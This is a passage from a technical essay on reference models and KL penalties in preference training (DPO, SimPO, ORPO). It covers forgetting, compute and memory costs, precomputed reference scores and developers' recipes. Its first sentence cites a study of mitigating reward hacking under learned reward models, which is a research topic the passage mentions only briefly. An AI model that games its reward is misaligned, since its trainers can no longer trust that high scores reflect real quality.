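Resets can also help when the reward is a learned model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares them with gradually weakening the penalty. In theory, the two are equivalent. Each round with a fresh reference multiplies the model's probabilities by another factor of $\exp(r/\beta)$, so $i$ rounds give the same result as training against the original reference with $\beta/i$. In practice, weakening the penalty worked better than keeping it fixed, and resets worked better still. The paper's explanation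 is that each new reference keeps the model near responses that the reward model scored well in the previous round. This suggests that online preference training needs something to limit drift at each stage, but the starting model doesn't have to fill that role.

### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that online training without a reference caused little forgetting, which is unexpected if drift from the starting model causes forgetting. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty, then tested its earlier abilities on six benchmarks, including MMLU and TruthfulQA. At similar performance on the new task, the GRPO models kept nearly all of their earlier abilities, while the supervised models lost much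 more.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to online training changing the model less. Suppose a model already solves a problem in 25% of its attempts. It can reach 100% by keeping its correct answers in their existing proportions and dropping the rest. The KL divergence from the starting model is then $\log 4$, or 1.39, the smallest possible for a model that is always right. If it instead learns to always give one solution from an outside source, which it would have written once in a million attempts, the divergence is 13.8. They prove that, under simplifying conditions, online training with a right-or-wrong reward finds the closest model that is always right. The proof doesn't cover learned rewards, which keep favoring further changes after an answer is good enough.

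They also found that the forward KL divergence on the new task's prompts predicted forgetting. In a small image-classification experiment, a curve fitted to this divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. For the language models, the figure was 71%. In the small experiment, the size of the change in the model's parameters was a much poorer predictor, accounting for 34% to 58% of the variation depending on how they measured it. This is a reason to be cautious about using a low learning rate, which limits parameter changes, in place of a reference model.

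On the science questions, a SimPO-style loss caused about as much drift and forgetting as supervised fine-tuning, and more than either of two online methods. None of the four methods used a reference model, but they differed in where the responses came from. The SimPO-style loss used correct answers from the fine-tuning data and incorrect ones from another model, whereas the online methods used the model's own samples. As printed, the loss also omits length normalization, so it is closer to the total-log-probability loss that made models verbose. Shenfeld and colleagues didn't run DPO, so the experiment doesn't show whether a reference model would have reduced the forgetting.

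Other work has found a weaker link between KL and forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025), which appeared at about the same time as *RL's Razor*, also found that GRPO drifted and forgot less than supervised fine-tuning. But the correlation between KL and forgetting was only 0.52, and more drift didn't always mean more forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, though with only six data points for each combination of model and task. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) is closer to preference training. It fine-tuned preference-trained models on new tasks and found that their safety and helpfulness scores fell as KL grew, though they fell less in larger models.

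The most direct challenge comes from Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*. They trained image-and-text models on five recent reasoning tasks, one after another, and found that reinforcement learning caused catastrophic forgetting. They suspect that earlier studies missed it by using old datasets that the models had probably seen, or too narrow a range of tasks. GRPO's KL penalty didn't prevent the forgetting and made the models slower to learn new tasks. On another set of visual tasks, *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that GRPO did slightly better with the penalty, but the differences were smaller than the reported uncertainty.

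Luo and colleagues argue that the penalty fails because it measures drift on the wrong prompts. It compares the two models on the new task, while forgetting depends on how the model's answers to earlier tasks have changed. They prove that performance on an earlier task can fall by at most

$$B \sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\, \bar{D}}$$

where $B$ is the range of possible rewards, $H$ is the maximum response length and $\bar{D}$ is the average KL divergence per token on the earlier task. The limit is loose for long responses. With rewards from 0 to 1, responses of up to 1,000 tokens and a divergence of just 0.0001 per token, it still allows a fall of 22 percentage points. The argument about prompts doesn't depend on how tight the limit is, however. Drift on new prompts indicates forgetting only if they resemble the old ones.

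DPO has the same weakness, because its loss uses the reference model only on the prompts and responses in the preference dataset. If these are mostly chat, the reference model does little to constrain how the trained model solves mathematics problems. This may be one reason DPO lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's GSM8K score about as much as SimPO did. Using the model's own samples didn't prevent the drop either, but those samples were generated before training, so they no longer represented the model once it began to change.

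## What dropping the reference saves, and what developers have chosen

A reference model only partly protects against drift and lost abilities, so even a modest saving might justify dropping it. Meng and colleagues reported that SimPO used about 20% less run time and 10% less peak memory than DPO when training Llama-3-8B on eight H100 GPUs. A rough count of operations and bytes gives nearly the same figures, and it can also be used to estimate the time and memory needed for set-ups they didn't measure.

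### Where the two percentages come from

A forward pass through a model with $N$ parameters takes about $2N$ arithmetic operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. The reference model needs only this forward pass. The model in training also needs a backward pass to calculate the gradients, which takes about twice as many operations and brings its total to about $6N$ per token. Developers often save memory by discarding the intermediate results of the forward pass, called activations, and recomputing them during the backward pass. That adds another $2N$, for a total of about $8N$.

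The reference model therefore accounts for 25% of the work ($2N/8N$) without recomputation and 20% ($2N/10N$) with it. The second figure matches the measurement, though this may be partly luck, because real run time also includes moving data between GPUs.

In a common set-up, training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient and 12 for the Adam optimizer, which keeps a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages. The reference model adds only 2 bytes for its weight, or 11% of the total of 18. For an 8-billion-parameter model, that is 16 GB for the reference and 128 GB for the model in training. Activations also take memory, which slightly lowers the reference's share, so one would expect to measure a saving of about 10%.

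Larger claims tend to count only the weights. Xu and colleagues object that DPO doubles memory use, which would be true if both models only generated text, but training one of them takes eight times as much memory as its weights alone. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* likewise says ORPO uses "50% less memory", and also puts the saving at 70 to 140 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model. The second claim is plausible, since a reference model of that size takes 140 GB at two bytes per parameter and 70 GB at one. But the model in training takes another 1,120 GB, so saving even 140 GB would reduce the total by only 11%.

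Developers can get half of this saving by storing the reference model at lower precision. A copy of a guide to the TRL library, hosted on Mintlify, shows how to load the reference model in 8-bit form, which takes about one byte per parameter. This makes the reference scores slightly less accurate.

An 11% saving can still determine whether a run fits in memory. Suppose a developer trains an 8-billion-parameter model on two 80 GB GPUs and splits everything evenly between them. With the reference model in memory, 16 GB in total is left for activations, and without it 32 GB is left. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* says that removing the reference model doubles the available memory and lets each GPU process four to eight pairs at a time instead of one or two. Available memory does double in this example, but on eight GPUs it would grow only from 496 GB to 512 GB. Splitting the reference model matters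 more with eight GPUs, because otherwise each one has to hold all 16 GB of it.

### Computing the reference scores once

Developers can keep the reference model's term in the DPO loss without holding the model in memory during training, by computing its outputs before training. DPO uses only the reference model's log-probabilities for the chosen and rejected responses in each preference pair. At 4 bytes each, these log-probabilities take 480 KB for 60,000 pairs, compared with 16 GB for the model that produced them. Length-normalized DPO requires nothing more from the reference model, because the training code can count the tokens.

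Meng and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that DPO can be as memory-efficient as SimPO if developers run the reference model's forward passes separately, but they add that this was not standard practice in 2024.

SimPO's saving in computation is harder to match, because the reference model still has to process the dataset once. The table gives the total number of operations for each token in the dataset, without recomputing activations:

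| | One pass through the data | Three passes | Twelve runs of one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, reference run during training | $8N$ | $24N$ | $96N$ |
| DPO, precomputed reference scores | $8N$ | $20N$ | $74N$ |
| No reference model | $6N$ | $18N$ | $72N$ |

If a developer trains once, for a single pass over the data, precomputing the reference model's scores saves nothing, and a reference-free loss takes 25% less computation. That saving falls to 10% over three passes and to less than 3% over twelve runs on the same data, because the developer can compute the scores once and reuse them.

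Developers normally run training several times to choose settings. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) describes how the company Atla used DPO with a likelihood term to train an 8-billion-parameter model that evaluates other models' answers. The developers considered three learning rates, two weights for the likelihood term and two strengths of weight decay, or twelve combinations in total. None of these settings affects the reference scores.

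Atla's training took 16 hours on eight H100s for one pass through the data. If the reference model was running throughout, dropping it would have saved three to four hours, or about 26 to 32 GPU hours. That is a real saving for one run, but searching for good settings could easily use more GPU time than that. SimPO has a setting that DPO lacks, the target margin $\gamma$. Each additional value tried requires another training run at $6N$ operations per token, three times the compute needed to calculate the reference scores once.

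The reference pass may also take less time than its operation count suggests. It doesn't need gradients or an optimizer, so each GPU has room for more responses at once.

### What training libraries do now

Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for DPO in TRL, describes an option to precompute the reference scores, which is off by default as of August 2026. The other defaults include three passes through the data and recomputation of activations, so training with the defaults takes $30N$ operations per token. Turning the option on reduces this to $26N$, while a reference-free loss would take $24N$. Most of DPO's extra computation at these settings therefore comes from rerunning the frozen reference model on the same text in the second and third passes.

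Open Instruct, the training code of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), routinely precomputes the reference model's scores. According to Ai2's documentation page *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, the program scores the dataset, removes the reference model from memory and then starts training, so users see no training losses for a while. Fireworks AI, which offers fine-tuning as a service, also stores and reuses reference scores. Meng and colleagues called this technique non-standard, but several tools now include it, and the 10% memory saving they reported from dropping the reference model doesn't apply to developers who use it.

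### When stored scores stop working

Stored scores are valid only for the exact text and model that produced them. Fireworks AI tells users to keep the base model, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and the conversation format consistent with the stored scores. If a change in formatting shifted the gap between a pair's two reference log-probabilities by 5, then with $\beta$ at 0.1 the pair's weight would start at 0.38 or 0.62 instead of 0.5, and the loss would compare the trained model with scores that don't match its actual starting point.

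Software can catch most of these mistakes. *logprob_cache / README.md* accompanies a file of scores that a user computed with the supervised fine-tuned version of Ai2's Olmo 3 7B. The file holds scores for 259,922 examples in only about 2 MB. Its name contains a code derived from the dataset, model, maximum length, loss and other settings. If any of these change, the code no longer matches and the training program ignores the file.

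Precomputing also fails if the reference model changes during training. TRL has an option that updates the reference model every 512 steps, by default mixing 60% of the current model's weights with 40% of the old reference's. Each update makes the stored scores out of date, and TRL doesn't let developers combine this option with precomputing. If the reference model changes only between rounds of training, as in Pang and colleagues' work on mathematics, developers can still precompute one set of scores for each round.

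TRL also can't precompute scores for a dataset that it streams instead of loading in full, and it can't combine precomputing with the Liger Kernel, a set of faster GPU routines that Hugging Face says increase training speed by 20% and reduce memory use by 60%. If those figures hold for DPO, a developer short of memory would save more by using the kernel and keeping the reference model running, since the reference takes up only about 11%. A later version of TRL could remove both restrictions.

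In online training, the reference model can't score responses in advance because the model being trained writes them as it goes. Dropping the reference is the only way to avoid this work. But the reference model's scoring takes a smaller share of the total time than it does offline, because writing the responses takes longer than scoring them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* estimates that generation takes 60–70% of the time in RLHF. If the reference model accounts for 20–25% of the remaining work, it adds at most about 6–10% to the total, and less if a reward model also has to score each response. Dropping the reference therefore saves the smallest share of time in the setting where Çağatan and Akgün found that models most needed a KL penalty.

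Some losses need more than one number per response. A full KL divergence at each position compares the probabilities that the two models give to every token in the vocabulary. For 60,000 pairs of 300-token responses and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, storing those probabilities at 2 bytes each would take about 9 terabytes. Keeping only the most likely tokens would shrink the file but make the divergence approximate. DPO avoids this because it needs only the log-probability of the text in the dataset. Even a variant of DPO that needed a separate score for every token would require a file of only about 144 MB.

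### Adapters that double as the reference

A developer who trains with low-rank adapters doesn't need a second copy of the model as the reference. Training leaves the original weights unchanged, so switching the adapter off restores the starting model, which can serve as the reference. TRL supports this, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide* uses it in its DPO example.

This matters more than it would in full training, because an adapter has few trainable values and needs little memory for gradients and optimizer data. The frozen model takes up most of the memory for weights, so for an 8-billion-parameter model, a separate reference would double that memory from 16 GB to 32 GB, much as Xu and colleagues feared. Switching the adapter off avoids the increase, so SimPO has almost no memory advantage over DPO in this setting.

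Dropping the reference can still save time when training an adapter. The reference pass takes $2N$ operations per token, as before, but training an adapter takes fewer operations than training the whole model because the backward pass doesn't need gradients for the frozen weights. Adapter training takes about $4N$ operations per token, or $6N$ with recomputation, so the reference pass accounts for a third of the total, or a quarter with recomputation. Precomputing the reference scores would remove most of this computation over repeated passes or runs.

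If preference training continues with the adapter from supervised fine-tuning, switching that adapter off gives the model as it was before fine-tuning, which is the wrong reference. Developers can avoid this by merging the adapter into the weights before preference training, or by keeping a frozen copy of it, which takes little memory.

### Skipping a training stage

ORPO can also save compute by doing without a separate fine-tuning stage. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned some of their models themselves on UltraChat-200k, a set of about 200,000 conversations, and then trained them on roughly 60,000 preference pairs. If every conversation and every response had the same length, the fine-tuning stage would take five times as much compute as one reference pass over the preference data, so skipping it would save far more than dropping the reference.

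The model then has to learn from the preference pairs everything it would have learned from the fine-tuning data. Meng and colleagues started ORPO from a fine-tuned model to get better results, which gives up the saving from skipping fine-tuning. A developer who begins with an existing instruction-tuned model has no fine-tuning stage to skip. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* warns that ORPO needs chosen responses that are good in themselves, not just better than the rejected ones. It also warns that developers have published few recipes for models with 70 billion parameters or more.

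### Published recipes

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert lists well-known models trained with DPO or one of its variants, including Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2 and 3, and Nemotron-4 340B. He writes that DPO spread only after developers had found suitable data and settings, particularly "surprisingly low learning rates". Low learning rates are therefore standard with a reference model too, not a special precaution for SimPO.

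The popularity of DPO is weak evidence that models need a reference. DPO came out in 2023, before CPO, ORPO and SimPO, and developers had time to build code and find settings for it. The savings in computation may also have been too small to give them much reason to switch. According to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, Meta chose DPO over PPO for Llama 3 because DPO needed less computation for large models and performed better. PPO can require a reward model and a value model (which estimates future reward) as well as the trained model and the reference, and it has to generate new responses throughout training. By choosing DPO, Meta had already avoided most of this extra work.

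Meta's recipe is more informative about what the reference model failed to prevent. One of the two changes that Meta made to stabilize DPO, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), was to add a likelihood term with a weight of 0.2. The term was meant to stop the chosen responses from becoming less probable and to preserve the format of the model's answers. Pang and colleagues used the same fix, which adds almost no computation because DPO already calculates the chosen response's log-probability.

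The other change was to leave formatting tokens, including the token that ends a response, out of the DPO loss. With those tokens included, Meta's models sometimes repeated text at the end of an answer or stopped abruptly. The researchers suspect this happened because the same tokens appear in both responses, so the loss pushes their probability up in one and down in the other. Liu, Liu and Cohan found that DPO greatly changed the probability of the end-of-sequence token, which fits this account. Both problems appeared in a large, well-funded project that used a reference model.

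Other developers copied these repairs. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) covers a family of Chinese models trained with one pass of DPO, a $\beta$ of 0.1 and a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$. The developers also used a likelihood term with a weight of 0.2, which they call crucial for performance, and left out the tokens that end a response. Atla gave its likelihood term a weight of 1. These recipes use both a reference model and the likelihood term that replaces it in CPO and ORPO, so the developers who chose them evidently didn't regard the two as alternatives.

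A reference-free loss would save the most computation when training makes a single pass over the data. TeleChat and Atla both trained this way, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends it because DPO overfits quickly. With one pass and no repeated runs, precomputing the reference log-probabilities saves memory but no computation, so dropping the reference would still save the full 20% to 25% of the computation.

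Ai2 kept the reference model but adopted SimPO's length normalization. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) released models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. They chose length-normalized DPO after the comparison described earlier, in which SimPO failed to improve on the starting model. Ai2 has since made this loss the default in Open Instruct, whose documentation refers readers to the SimPO paper for details. Open Instruct also provides scripts for reproducing the DPO versions of Tülu 3 8B and of OLMo 2 7B and 13B. TRL now also offers length normalization as a DPO option and credits it to SimPO.

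Open Instruct makes Ai2's choice more practical by computing the reference model's scores before training, which frees the memory that model would otherwise occupy. For a model with 405 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, that is 810 GB, more than ten 80 GB GPUs can hold.

*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (October 2026) describes a recipe that uses the reference model as a much tighter constraint. It trains two Japanese models with ordinary DPO, using total log-probabilities, a $\beta$ of 0.5 and the fine-tuned starting model as the reference. With that $\beta$, a pair's weight drops below 5% once the gap between its two responses has shifted by about 6 in total log-probability. If both responses are 1,000 tokens long, raising each token's log-probability by 0.003 in one and lowering it by 0.003 in the other would be enough. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* suggests a $\beta$ of 0.5 for training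 that must not damage a model's existing capabilities, and SimPO has no equivalent setting.

One of the LLM-jp-4 models is a mixture of experts with 32 billion parameters, of which it uses about 3 billion for each token. A reference copy would take 64 GB of memory but no more computation than an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model. For such models, memory is the larger burden, and precomputing the reference's log-probabilities avoids keeping the copy in memory during training.

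Hugging Face used anchored preference optimization (APO), a variant of DPO that keeps the reference model, for its 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3. TRL's documentation describes two versions of APO. One makes chosen responses more likely and rejected ones less likely, and is meant for a model whose own answers are worse than the chosen ones. The other makes both less likely, but lowers the probability of rejected responses more, and is meant for a model that already answers better than its training data. APO therefore lets developers decide whether chosen responses become more or less likely, which neither DPO nor SimPO specifies.

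LG AI Research is an exception among these developers, because it trained its EXAONE reasoning models with SimPER, a loss that has no reference model. In the earlier notation, SimPER minimizes

$$e^{\ell(y_l)} - e^{\ell(y_w)}$$

where $\ell$ is a response's average log-probability per token. It has no $\beta$ or $\gamma$ to tune, so it avoids the extra search that could cancel SimPO's saving. It also pushes less on rejected responses that are already unlikely. The push is proportional to $e^{\ell(y_l)}$, which is 0.37 when the rejected response averages −1.0 per token and 0.05 when it averages −3.0. SimPO's weight lacks this protection when both responses are unlikely. But SimPER's push on the chosen response shrinks in the same way, so the loss would do little to recover a good response once its probability had fallen.
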